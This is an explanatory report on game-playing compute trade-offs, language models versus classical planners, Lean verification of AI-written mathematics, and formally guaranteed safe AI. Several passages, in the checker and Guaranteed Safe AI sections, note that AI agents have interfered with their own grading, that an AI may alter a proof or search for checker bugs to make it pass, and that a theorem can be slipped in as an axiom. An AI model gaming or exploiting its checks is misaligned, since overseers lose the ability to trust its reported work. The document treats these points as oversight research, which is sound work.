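Jones trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9 and saved 2,800 snapshots of them during training. In the range where strength was still rising, ten times as much training computation added about 500 Elo points. A player with twice its opponent's training computation won about two-thirds of the time. Adding one row and one column to the board multiplied the computation needed for perfect play by seven.

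He then took snapshots for the 9×9 board and varied the size of their searches from 1 to 512 positions. For every tenfold increase in training computation, a player could use about 15 times less computation during the game and remain equally strong, until the search contained only one position.

Suppose a network costs 1,000 units of computation to train and needs to search 225 positions per move to reach a certain strength. If the network stays the same size, the exchange rate gives these equally strong players:

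| Training computation | Positions searched per move |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 225 |
| 10,000 | 15 |
| 100,000 | 1 |

Which option uses the least compute depends on how many moves the player will make, because training happens once while search uses compute on every move. Suppose searching 225 positions takes 0.01 units of compute. Moving from the first row to the second adds 9,000 units of training and saves about 0.0093 units per move, so it reduces total compute after roughly 960,000 moves. Searching more would therefore take far less compute for one important game, but the extra training would soon save compute overall for a website that plays millions of moves a day.

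Jones had thought of computation during a game as much "cheaper" than computation in training, so he was surprised by how easily one could replace the other. He later reasoned that a search has to find a good move in only one position, whereas training has to improve the network's play in every position that might come up.

If the same rate applied to chess, replacing a search of a million positions would take about 126,000 times as much training, but nobody has shown that it does. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that later work found similar gains from training in Connect Four and Pentago, which are also fairly small games. *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) warns that the pattern in those games might not hold for chess or Go, which have many more possible moves. In 9×9 Hex, the best networks also play about as well as a program known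 to be perfect, so further search cannot improve their play. Chess engines are still improving, and nobody knows how far they are from perfect play.

For general models, the economics probably matter as much as how much search a given amount of training can replace. Ruoss and colleagues showed that a small transformer can play strong chess after enough specialised training, so today's general models play far below the level that networks of their kind can reach. But a developer has little reason to pay for that training when any model with internet access can download Stockfish for free.

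### A modern engine on a 1995 computer

Search has also become much more efficient. In *Could a modern chess engine on a Pentium have defeated Kasparov*, Carlini (2026) ran Stockfish on a desktop computer with 64 megabytes of memory and a 200 MHz Pentium Pro, a processor released in November 1995. Language models wrote the conversion code, another case of general models building narrow systems that play better than they do.

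Carlini's old computer, running the modern engine, played 100 games against a modern computer running Crafty, a competitive engine from 1996. The old computer won 78, drew 17 and lost 5. An earlier experiment, *Measuring hardware overhang*, simulated slower computers by limiting how many positions Stockfish 8 could examine, but Carlini used an actual old computer.

A separate set of tests compared better software with faster hardware. At one second per move, the original Crafty had a rating of 1999 on the Pentium. Moving it to a modern processor raised the rating to 2614, a gain of 615 points. Keeping the Pentium but adding modern search methods and a neural network for evaluation raised the rating to 2718, a gain of 719. Carlini attributes 720 of the 1,335 points gained since 1996 to software. The ratings have margins of error of up to 97 points, so software and hardware may have contributed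 about equally.

Stockfish did even better on the Pentium. After tuning, it reached a rating of 2846 at one second per move and 3180 at 30 seconds. Carlini estimates 3300 at normal tournament speed and concludes that the machine would easily have beaten Kasparov, whose rating was just under 2800. That conclusion is plausible but less certain than the match result, because Carlini extrapolated the 3300 figure from faster games and Kasparov earned his rating against people.

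IBM's Deep Blue, which beat Kasparov in 1997, used 480 custom chess chips and examined more than 200 million positions a second. A modern engine running on a Pentium can't come close to that speed, so it has to choose better positions to examine and judge them more accurately. Part of that improvement comes from training. Stockfish first included a neural network in version 12, released in September 2020. On the same hardware, version 12 rated 90 to 168 points higher than the previous version from January, according to Computer Chess Index, although the release also contained other changes.

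## Planning: how frontier models now compare with classical planners

In 2023 and 2024, most tests suggested that language models could not plan reliably. As late as July 2025, *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) called it uncertain whether such models could produce plans that work when carried out. Since then, a general model with no tools has solved slightly more tasks than the best classical planners in a demanding test.

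### What a planner has to do

In the delivery example, a truck and a package start in Paris, and the goal is to get the package to London. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false.

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load the package in Paris | The truck and package are in Paris | The package is in the truck | The package is in Paris |
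| Drive to London | The truck is in Paris, and a road leads to London | The truck is in London | The truck is in Paris |
| Unload the package in London | The package is in the truck, and the truck is in London | The package is in London | The package is in the truck |

Anyone can solve this at a glance, but the number of possible situations grows very quickly as cities and packages are added. With ten cities, ten packages and one truck, the truck can be in ten places and each package in eleven (any city or the truck), which makes about 260 billion situations.

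Planners therefore use heuristics, quick estimates of how far a situation is from the goal. One common heuristic is based on solving an easier version of the task in which actions never make anything false, so a truck that drives from Paris to London counts as being in both cities. Another uses landmarks, facts that every successful plan must make true at some point, such as the package being in the truck. LAMA, a planner from 2008 that researchers still use as a baseline, combines both.

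In satisficing planning, any valid plan will do. Optimal planning requires a shortest plan, which is much harder to guarantee because the planner also has to show that no shorter plan exists.

### The test on 360 new tasks

Corrêa and colleagues compared general models with planners on eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. They generated 45 new tasks for each domain so that the models were unlikely to have seen the answers in training. The tasks were far larger than PlanBench's, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld instead of five, and some plans had more than 1,000 steps.

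Each model received the domain and task files, worked examples from two other domains and a checklist of common mistakes. It had one attempt and no tools, so it could not run a search program. The planners were LAMA and two winners from the 2023 competition, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu, and each had 30 minutes per task. The researchers also replaced every name in the files with a random string and ran the models again.

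| Domain (45 tasks each) | LAMA | DecStar | Scorpion Maidu | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 28 | 26 | 29 | 34 | 31 |
| Childsnack | 18 | 31 | 23 | 44 | 40 |
| Floortile | 10 | 10 | 21 | 25 | 18 |
| Miconic | 45 | 45 | 45 | 36 | 35 |
| Rovers | 34 | 28 | 31 | 16 | 15 |
| Sokoban | 21 | 17 | 22 | 15 | 14 |
| Spanner | 15 | 38 | 30 | 45 | 44 |
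| Transport | 33 | 32 | 33 | 30 | 34 |
| Total | 204 | 227 | 234 | 245 | 231 |

Other models did less well. On the ordinary tasks, Gemini 3 Pro solved 233, GPT-5 solved 205 and DeepSeek-R1 solved 157. Progress was very fast. GPT-3.5 solved none of the tasks, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, solved 20. GPT-5 came out less than four months later, and Corrêa and colleagues think its training for reasoning probably explains the jump.

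The results with scrambled names are the strongest evidence against the sceptics of 2024, who expected models to fail without familiar words to rely on. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost only 6% of its score and finished three tasks behind Scorpion Maidu, whose score does not depend on the names. Other models lost more, with GPT-5 losing about a quarter of its score and DeepSeek-R1 about 40%.

Gemini's lead of 11 ordinary tasks is too small to show that it is the better planner. Each model had only one attempt per task, and chance seems to move the scores by several tasks. For example, Gemini solved four more Transport tasks with scrambled names than with ordinary ones, though scrambling should not make a task easier. Someone who used the best of the three planners in each domain would also have solved 253 tasks, eight more than Gemini.

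### Where the model won and lost

Gemini had its clearest wins in Childsnack and Spanner. Childsnack involves making sandwiches and serving them to children, some of whom have allergies. In Spanner, a worker collects spanners on the way to a gate and uses them to tighten nuts there. Corrêa and colleagues observe that models do especially well where the same pattern of actions repeats. Picking up each spanner on the way and then tightening the nuts solves every Spanner task, so a model that has found this procedure only has to follow it.

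A planner has no set procedure to follow, and its heuristics can mislead it. In Spanner, each spanner works only once and the worker can't go back for more. But LAMA uses a heuristic based on a simplified task in which nothing becomes false, so one spanner could tighten every nut. The heuristic therefore assigns no value to collecting the others, which probably explains why LAMA solved only 15 of the Spanner tasks.

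Gemini did worst in Rovers, where up to 29 vehicles have to collect samples, take pictures and transmit data. It also trailed all three planners in Sokoban. A simple recipe seems less likely to work in these two domains. In Sokoban, one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable, so a program has to explore alternatives.

The losses in Miconic need a different explanation, because the method for solving it is simple. A lift fetches each passenger and takes them to the right floor. All three planners solved every task, while Gemini missed nine. Some tasks had hundreds of passengers, and LAMA's longest plan had 1,438 steps. A model that averaged one mistake per 2,000 steps would get about half of its plans of that length wrong. Long plans are still possible, though, since GPT-5 wrote a valid Miconic plan with 1,729 steps.

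Scrambling the names did not always hide what a task was about. Gemini's written reasoning showed that it consistently recognised Blocksworld, Floortile, Sokoban and Transport from their structure, but never the other four domains. It identified Sokoban, for example, from the way objects moved around a grid. In the domains it recognised, it could have used methods it remembered from training.

Scrambling reduced the number of tasks Gemini solved from 141 to 134 in the domains it did not recognise, and from 104 to 97 in the ones it did. If its score had depended on recognition, the drop should have been much larger in the domains it did not recognise. Remembered methods may have helped with some tasks, but they can't account for most of the result.

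### Shortest plans for moving blocks

A valid plan can still be longer than necessary. In Blocksworld, Gemini 3.1 Pro often put every block on the table and then built the required towers. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues, 2026) therefore tested whether the earlier Gemini 3 Pro could find the shortest plans.

In most of their tasks, the goal was to build a new tower out of target blocks buried in existing towers. The task file listed the facts in a shuffled order, so the model had to work out for itself which blocks stood on which. When every target is in a different tower, a formula gives the length of the shortest plan:

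steps = 2 × (number of blocks on top of targets) + 2 × (number of targets − 1)

Each block in the way takes two steps, one to lift it and one to put it on the table. Each target block except the bottom one also takes two, one to pick it up and one to stack it. In one task, Gemini had to put block 3 on block 16. Seven blocks stood on block 3 and three on block 16, so the shortest plan had 2 × 10 + 2 × 1 = 22 steps, and Gemini found it.

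| Type of task | Tasks | Solved by LAMA | Solved by Gemini 3 Pro | Gemini's plan was the shortest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One target in very tall towers | 48 | 2 | 13 | 13 |
| Many towers, one target in each | 43 | 5 | 14 | 9 |
| More towers, height and targets together | 33 | 7 | 16 | 16 |
| Two targets in each tower | 50 | 10 | 18 | 5 |

When towers, height and targets increased together, LAMA solved no task with more than 23 towers. Gemini solved one with 46 towers in 422 steps, the fewest possible. Bohnet and colleagues also ran A* search with the LM-Cut heuristic, a planner that guarantees shortest plans, but it finished only the very smallest of the 174 tasks.

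These results understate the planners' ability, because the planners had only 60 seconds per task. Corrêa and colleagues allowed 30 minutes per task, and LAMA solved 28 of their 45 Blocksworld tasks. Planners like LAMA usually start by listing every possible action. With 600 blocks, there are about 360,000 ways to put one block on another, so LAMA may have spent much of its minute listing them.

The first three types of task also split into independent parts. Gemini could uncover one target and move on to the next tower without ever having to reconsider. Bohnet and colleagues attribute its success to this kind of splitting. They found that it used about 47 reasoning tokens per step of the shortest plan, however long the plan was, which suggests that it was following a procedure rather than comparing many alternatives.

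Gemini did much worse at finding shortest plans when the parts interacted. With two targets in each tower, it had to keep switching between towers, and only 5 of its 50 plans were as short as possible. Most of its other valid plans were about 25% to 35% longer than necessary. The paper's main text gives a success rate of about 58% on these tasks, but its detailed results show 18 valid plans out of 50, or 36%.

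LAMA found shorter plans than Gemini on two of the interacting tasks. With eight towers, LAMA's plan had 84 steps and Gemini's had 110. Gemini's plans were shorter on larger tasks. With 12 towers, Gemini's plan had 182 steps and LAMA's had 260.

### How narrow is a classical planner?

In both comparisons, the losing planners were fairly general programs themselves. Stockfish plays only chess, but LAMA accepts any domain written in its version of PDDL, including lifts, sandwiches and planetary rovers. Its only information about spanners came from the rules in the file.

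Planning researchers take this generality seriously. In *Planner Museum*, Lequen, Joergensen and colleagues (2026) collected 29 planners from 25 years of competitions and ran them on 42 domains. They excluded the SGPlan family because its 2008 entry had relied on knowledge of particular domains, which they considered unfair.

Gemini beat LAMA on the Blocksworld tasks that follow the formula, but it could at best have tied with a planner built only for Blocksworld. For these tasks, a short program could trace each tower, clear the targets and print a shortest plan almost immediately.

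"Narrow" is therefore a matter of degree. The Blocksworld program handles one puzzle, LAMA handles many kinds of formal planning task, and Gemini can also read an email explaining what a customer wants. The planning results are evidence that a very general system can match a moderately general one. They are weaker evidence about chess, where developers have tuned engines for a single game over decades.

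The choice of domains strongly affects how systems this broad compare. Lequen and colleagues found that the 2023 planner Levitron had the best total, with 953 solved tasks, while Fast Forward, from 2000, solved 537. Yet System R, also from 2000, solved all 30 tasks in the Scanalyzer domain, where almost no other planner solved more than 20. That result doesn't make System R the better planner overall. A test with more domains like Spanner would have favoured Gemini, and one with more like Rovers would have favoured the planners.

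### Guarantees and cost

Classical planners still have three advantages. The first is that a sound planner returns only valid plans, whereas Gemini can return invalid plans that look just like valid ones. On one task in Bohnet and colleagues' test, the shortest plan had 540 steps, and Gemini wrote a 540-step plan that did not work. Only a validator would catch such a mistake reliably.

Planners can also guarantee that a plan is the shortest possible. Gemini often found a shortest plan but did not prove that no shorter one existed. The researchers could tell only because they had a formula for the minimum length. A* with LM-Cut provides the guarantee when it finishes. On larger tasks it may not finish, so the user may have to choose between a good plan without a guarantee and no plan at all.

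The largest practical difference between language models and classical planners is in the computing resources they need. In Corrêa and colleagues' test, each planner ran on one processor core with 8 gibibytes of memory, while DeepSeek-R1, which solved fewer tasks than any of the planners, needs more than 1,000 gibibytes on specialised chips. Corrêa and colleagues estimate that language models use orders of magnitude more energy and time than planners, even when they solve as many tasks.

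Seipp, one of the three researchers, said in a June 2026 talk that using a language model as the planner is "still rarely the best choice". He prefers to have the model build parts of a planner, which is faster and cheaper and can preserve the guarantees, according to the talk's abstract on the page for ICAPS's *3rd Workshop on Planning in the Era of LLMs* (2026).

### Replies and newer tests

The earlier sceptics do not seem to have published a direct reply to either comparison. Kambhampati is still working on how to check models' answers, and in July 2026 gave an invited talk about it, *On the Role of Verifiers and Thinking Traces in Reasoning Models*. Some recent models now do much better on PlanBench, his group's original benchmark. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash, without a planner, solved an average of 97% of tasks across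 four PlanBench datasets, including ones with disguised names. GPT-5.4 did much worse without a planner.

Other researchers remain doubtful. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) still lists multi-step planning among the things AI does poorly. Lappin (2026), in *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, argues that models rely mainly on recognising patterns and struggle with unfamiliar versions of a problem. His evidence includes a study of route planning, packing and graph colouring, in which accuracy fell quickly as the problems grew. A simple rule that always takes the best immediate option did at least as well as most of the models. But that study used GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, which came out before the models that made substantial gains in planning.

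In *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a possible reason for the uneven results. They gave models 1,040 questions about planning tasks and looked for patterns in which ones each model answered correctly. The answers were most consistent with two separate abilities. One is following individual steps, such as deciding whether an action is possible and what it would change. The other is reasoning about the whole task, such as whether a situation can ever arise or which facts every plan must pass through.

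In their statistical model, the chance of a correct answer is the product of the chances for the two abilities. A model with a 95% chance on the steps and a 30% chance on the whole task succeeds only about 29% of the time. Larger models and longer reasoning improved performance on the steps but barely changed performance on the whole task. This would fit Gemini's trouble with Sokoban, where a player has to notice when a push makes the goal unreachable. But Huang and colleagues tested only open models with at most 27 billion parameters, so the same limit may not apply to the strongest models.

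Planning also gets harder when a model has to act as it goes. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) described 50 tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version. In one condition, the model wrote out a full plan. In the other, it acted step by step in a simulator, could inspect the situation at any time, and failed as soon as it tried an impossible action.

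The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a full plan, but no setup solved more than 40% by acting in the simulator. This is surprising, because an agent could have written the same full plan and then carried it out. The agents changed things much more often than they checked them, and most failures came from trying an action whose preconditions weren't met. For example, a delivery agent might try to unload a package it had never loaded.

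Ten of the tasks were impossible, and the models recognised this in fewer than 10% of attempts. Neither Corrêa and colleagues nor Bohnet and colleagues tested whether models could recognise impossible tasks, since they counted only valid plans. The figures may understate current models' ability, because the four models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and fairly old. o1-preview already struggled with impossible goals in 2024, and testing the strongest current models would show whether this weakness remains.

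Real delivery and staffing problems also involve quantities and time, such as fuel, vehicle capacity and shift lengths. Corrêa and colleagues left these out and call them an open challenge. Classical planning has contests that cover part of this, including the numeric tracks that the International Planning Competition (2026) scheduled for May and June. The closest evidence for general models comes from an experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues on scheduling, packing and routing, in which Gemini 3.1 Pro did better with an existing solver than with a search program of its own.

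## What a formal checker can establish about an AI's work

The validator VAL can catch a faulty plan from Gemini, even though it cannot write a good one itself. People who want to oversee very capable AI systems hope this will generalise. Checking an answer can be much easier than finding it, so a simple, sound checker might let us rely on work from a system far more capable than the checker or its users.

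The RSA records are the strongest example of this argument. The factoring took GPU-years, but anyone can confirm the result with a single multiplication, without relying on Claude's competence or honesty.

A formal checker can confirm an AI's answer only if the answer comes with evidence short enough to check. For a plan, the list of actions is the evidence. A chess engine's choice of move usually comes with no such evidence. Claims that a goal is unreachable can be just as hard to check, because while one working plan proves that a goal is reachable, proving that no plan exists may mean ruling out billions of situations.

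Mathematics is a good place to test the argument because a complete formal proof is sufficient evidence for its conclusion, even when the conclusion is that something is impossible. General models now produce a great deal of mathematics, and a program can check much of it.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most mathematicians who formally check proofs use Lean, the language AlphaProof also works in. They can build on Mathlib, a shared library of nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

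Lean treats a statement as a type, which is a description of a kind of object, and a proof as an object of that type. "Whole number" is a type, for example, and 7 is an object of that type. Checking a proof therefore means checking that an object has the type it should have. This small theorem says that if a and b are both true, then b and a are both true:

```
theorem swap (a b : Prop) : a ∧ b → b ∧ a :=
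  fun ⟨ha, hb⟩ => ⟨hb, ha⟩
```

The formal statement is a ∧ b → b ∧ a, where ∧ means "and" and the arrow means "implies". The second line is the proof term. It is a function that takes a proof of "a and b", splits it into a proof of a (called ha) and a proof of b (called hb), and returns the two in the opposite order. The kernel, the part of Lean that has the final say, checks the term like this:

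1. The input is a proof of a ∧ b, so ha proves a and hb proves b.
2. The output has to prove b ∧ a, so it must consist of a proof of b followed by a proof of a.
3. The function returns hb and then ha, which match, so the kernel accepts the proof.

If the function returned ha first, the kernel would reject the term, because ha is a proof of a and the first position requires a proof of b.

Few people write long proofs this way. They use tactics, as AlphaProof does, to build the proof term for them. The encyclopedia article *Lean (proof assistant)* proves the same theorem with tactics that split the goal in two and settle each half, and then again with a single command, `grind`, that finds the whole proof. Tactics can be long, complicated programs and may contain mistakes, but this doesn't make a proof unsafe, because the kernel checks the finished term however it was made. A language model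 is one more untrusted source of terms, and Freer and Subramanian (2026), in *Lean*, describe this combination of a small trusted kernel and untrusted proof terms as a natural fit for AI.

In Lean, the word `sorry` can stand in for a missing proof, as overreacted's *The Math Is Haunted* explains. Anyone who receives a Lean file should therefore check that it contains no `sorry`.

Until recently, the main obstacle was the work of writing formal proofs. Hales estimates that the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres, took about 20 years of human labour. In September 2026, Anthropic announced an AI-written formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that had taken 11 days.

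### The 722 manuscripts

The largest test so far began on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts with solutions to, or progress on, 372 mathematical problems. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that the average result took the equivalent of roughly three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. No group of experts could referee that many papers quickly. About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026).

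OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on. None of the three had Lean code, according to the Xena Project. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, and the changes included repaired proofs and corrected statements. The mathematician Alex Townsend told Retraction Watch that he expected more errors to turn up.

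The numbers alone are weak evidence that Lean kept such errors out of the papers with code. If the three withdrawals had been independent and random, all three would have been of papers without code about one time in six. They were not independent, since a single mistake caused them all. The papers with code may also have been sounder to begin with, because attempts to formalise a wrong proof tend to fail, which leaves the paper without code.

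The better reason for confidence is that Lean's kernel would reject a proof that depends on a wrong sign, because such a proof contains a step that doesn't follow. But this check covers only what the code proves, and some of OpenAI's code proved less than the paper it came with.

The Xena Project counted 290 theorems with Lean code and found that for around 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. In one of the papers, OpenAI claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem from 1960. The main theorem in the accompanying Lean code is only the paper's Corollary 5.4, an impressive but smaller result, so the Lean check does not establish the conjecture. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, and it seems to have published while some of the formal proofs were incomplete. Quartz (2026) reports that all ten results in OpenAI's release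 two months earlier had complete Lean proofs, with no `sorry`, the placeholder Lean accepts for a missing proof.

A partial check can still settle the main question. In December 2026, OpenAI posted six papers claiming a disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that a space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere must also have the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) reports that the Lean proof covers one counterexample and that a separate build report records Lean's acceptance of it. One counterexample is enough to disprove the conjecture, provided the formal statement is right. The papers also claim infinitely many counterexamples, which the Lean proof does not cover, although a reader told that "the result was checked in Lean" could easily assume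 it does.

### Whether the statement says what was meant

The Xena Project recommends asking four questions before relying on Lean code, especially if an AI wrote it. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* lists them and applies them to the site's own 26 Lean files.

| Question | What could go wrong |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement match the informal one? | The code proves a different or weaker theorem |
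| Does the code compile? | The proof is broken, or nobody has run it |
| Does it use only the stated axioms? | The proof assumes something it should have proved |
| Does a second kernel agree? | A bug in the first kernel let a bad proof through |

A computer can answer the last three questions, but someone has to read the code to answer the first, which is also where Artificial Wasteland found the most problems. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages claimed more than the files proved. Two files had also stopped compiling under the newest version of Lean. These results come from a small sample on one site, but they agree with what the Xena Project found in OpenAI's release.

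Even short statements can be wrong. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem in which aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ for natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3. This looks right but is false in Lean, where 0 is a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

That mistake is fairly harmless, because no one can prove a false statement and the failure would reveal the error. A mistake that makes a statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose someone adds a condition that no number can meet, such as n being both at least 3 and less than 3. The theorem then applies to no numbers, and Lean will accept a very short proof of it. *Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean*, a university lecture, warns that translation into Lean is the step where a proof can pass the check but establish the wrong theorem.

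People still have to confirm that the formal statement expresses the theorem they care about, and how much this weakens the case for checkers depends on how long the statement is. Miranda (2026) argues in *Asking the Right Question* that Lean makes oversight manageable because people no longer have to follow the proof, and checking the statement takes far less work. Fermat's Last Theorem supports this view, since its statement fits on one line and Anthropic's proof runs to 13 million.

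The classification of finite simple groups supports it less well. This theorem lists all the basic building blocks of finite groups, which mathematicians use to describe symmetry, and the company Axiom announced a formal proof of it in October 2026. Understanding the statement requires understanding the definitions of the groups on the list. The Xena Project estimates that the crucial definitions take up around 5,600 lines of AI-written code, and it had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all the definitions of the most irregular groups. Stating the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib.

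According to the Xena Project, the strongest evidence that Axiom stated the theorem correctly is that Axiom proved it. If one of the groups had been defined wrongly, the list would probably have been incorrect and the theorem false, like the version of Fermat's theorem that allowed zeros. This reasoning doesn't rule out mistakes that make a theorem easier to prove.

The length of a statement is partly a temporary problem, because once experts have checked a definition and added it to Mathlib, everyone can use it without reading it again. But AI can now produce definitions much faster than experts can check them, so the backlog of unchecked definitions may grow.

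People sometimes disagree about whether a formal statement correctly expresses the intended mathematics. One of the ten results from August was a counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, which is about when two different groups can produce the same algebraic structure. The counterexample requires two groups with certain properties, and Lean accepted OpenAI's 37,000 lines of code. The next day, J. L. Nielsen of the University of Kansas objected that one of the groups lacks those properties, according to the Chinese news report *数学家24小时驳回OpenAI攻破的猜想* (梦晨, 2026). Nielsen wrote the objections in Lean too. Whoever is right, running the kernel again won't settle the dispute, which is over whether the code's definitions match the usual mathematical ones.

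In September, OpenAI published a written proof about the equations of fluid flow together with a Lean version. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) report in *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* that the Lean proof doesn't correspond to the written one. An AI told to produce Lean code that compiles may change the argument to get it to compile. Bastounis et al. also prove that resolving the ambiguities in mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem (determining whether a given program will ever stop), which no algorithm can solve.

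This is a good reason not to treat a Lean check as a review of the paper. It matters less to someone who only wants to know whether the theorem is true, because if the formal statement is right, any proof Lean accepts is enough, even one unrelated to the written argument. The result about ambiguity covers every possible text, so it doesn't stop a mathematician from reading a particular statement and seeing what it means.

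### How far to trust the kernel

Lean's kernel is a program, and in July 2026 it turned out to have a serious bug. Someone working with an AI produced a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known open problem about whole numbers, and the kernel accepted it. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) explains that the proof exploited a programming mistake, not a flaw in the theory behind Lean. The developers posted a fix within an hour of receiving the formal report.

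Mathematicians guard against such bugs by running a second kernel written by someone else. But a week-old version of nanoda, the main alternative, also accepted the false proof, because of an unrelated bug that its developers had already fixed. A search with a specialised AI then found more mistakes in the official kernel, and nanoda caught all of them. A second kernel is therefore worth having, but users need to keep both up to date.

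The episode weakens the simplest version of the easier-to-check argument, which relies only on the checker being small. A capable system can search for flaws in a checker as well as for proofs. But people can also use AI to find those flaws and then fix them permanently, which they can't do with a human referee's tendency to miss sign errors.

Another precaution is to prevent whoever supplies the proof from changing the theorem statement. Comparator, a tool listed in Lean's package index, Reservoir, takes two files. A trusted person writes the first, which contains the theorem to prove, and an untrusted person or AI writes the second, which contains the proof. Comparator checks whether the second file proves exactly what the first states, using only permitted axioms. Without that restriction, someone could add the theorem itself as an axiom and "prove" it in one line.

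Checking also takes computing power. When the Xena Project tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, an ordinary machine quickly ran out of memory. The proof compiled on a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Checking the proof is still far easier than finding it, but most readers would have to trust someone else's report of the result.

In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says that he believes claims verified in Lean but that this is "basically an appeal to authority". He doesn't count himself as knowing a result until he has studied it and convinced himself. His point is fair, since Lean's kernel can't supply understanding. For oversight, though, it is more useful to compare Lean with other authorities, such as referees. Relying on a referee's report also requires trust,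 and nobody else can rerun the referee's review as they can a Lean check.

### From proofs to programs and plans

Software is the next easiest thing to check, because a program's behaviour follows exact rules. In *Lean*, de Moura (2026) describes how a general AI translated zlib, a widely used compression library, into Lean and proved that compressing any data smaller than a gibibyte, at any setting, and then decompressing it returns the original data.

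The theorem is much stronger than a test, which covers only the files someone tried. But it doesn't guarantee that the compressed file is any smaller, since two programs that copied their input would also satisfy it. It also doesn't cover speed or how the decompressor handles a damaged file. The new library passed zlib's ordinary tests as well, which gives some evidence about the properties the theorem leaves out.

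A plan for the physical world can fail even when its goal is exactly right, because the domain file may omit something that matters. In the example of the truck that has to carry a package from Paris to London, VAL correctly validates the plan "load, drive, unload" against a domain file that doesn't include fuel. If the real truck has only enough fuel for 200 kilometres, it will stop long before it reaches London.

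The obvious fix is to add fuel to the domain file, so that driving requires enough for the journey and reduces the amount in the tank. VAL would then reject the old plan at its second step, and a planner would have to add a stop at a filling station. But the file still wouldn't mention border closures, limits on drivers' hours or a flat tyre. As in mathematics, someone has to make sure that the statement is right, but a plan also needs someone to check that the description of the world is right, which no proof can establish.

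### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to extend formal checking to AI systems that act in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse, Bengio and colleagues (2024) set out the general approach in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. It has three parts:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect the world
- a safety specification, which describes mathematically which effects are acceptable
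- a verifier, which provides a checkable proof that the AI meets the specification according to the world model

The delivery example has simple versions of all three. The domain file is the world model, the goal is the specification, and VAL is the verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues propose far more ambitious versions. Their world model would have to represent uncertainty, and the proof would cover every situation in the model instead of a single plan. The guarantee could be probabilistic, for example that the chance of a dangerous failure in a year is less than one in a million.

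Formal checking doesn't always require proving things directly about a huge neural network, which would be extremely hard. A general model could, for example, design a small controller for a power grid and write a proof that the controller keeps the voltage within safe limits. Engineers would then check the proof and install the controller, and they wouldn't need to understand the model that designed it, however large it was.

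In *Provably Safe Systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that mathematical proofs of safety are the only path to controllable artificial general intelligence. They start from the fact that no system, however intelligent, can prove a false statement. They propose that computers should run a powerful program only if it comes with a proof that it obeys rules written by people. Special hardware would enforce this, and a chip might not work without proof that its operator had met certain conditions. AI would do the difficult work of finding the proofs, and might also turn skills learned by neural networks into ordinary code that a program can verify.

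AI agents have interfered with their own grading, so the checker, the specification and the world model also need protection from the system being checked.

### Objections about the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that a proof is about symbols, not the world. It guarantees something real only to the extent that its model of the world is accurate, and no accurate model exists for many of the dangers people worry about. For example, proving that a DNA sequence is harmless would require modeling what it does in a human body. Nobody can do that in nearly enough detail, and Dickson doubts that better AI will change this soon, partly because the necessary measurements don't exist either.

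One reply is that a world model can be useful without being accurate, provided its estimates are cautious. Suppose a truck must drive 460 kilometres from Paris to London and uses between 25 and 35 litres of fuel per 100 kilometres, depending on traffic and weather. Nobody can predict the exact figure, but at the worst rate the truck needs 161 litres. If the tank contains 200 litres, the truck has enough fuel at any rate in that range. Engineers reason similarly when they design a bridge for the heaviest load they expect.

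However, a more cautious model can make the checker reject good plans. If the planner allows for rates of up to 50 litres, the journey could take 230 litres, and the checker will reject a plan that would almost certainly have worked. For something as complicated as a human body, a model cautious enough to be safe might rule out nearly every useful action. Someone also has to choose the range, using measurement and judgement, and the guarantee is only as reliable as that choice.

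Another reply is to keep monitoring the system after the proof is done. If the truck has used far more fuel by Calais than the model allows, the driver knows that the guarantee no longer applies and can stop to refuel. Similarly, an AI controller could switch to a simpler, safer backup. This works when problems develop slowly and a safe backup exists, so it would be little help after the release of a dangerous virus.

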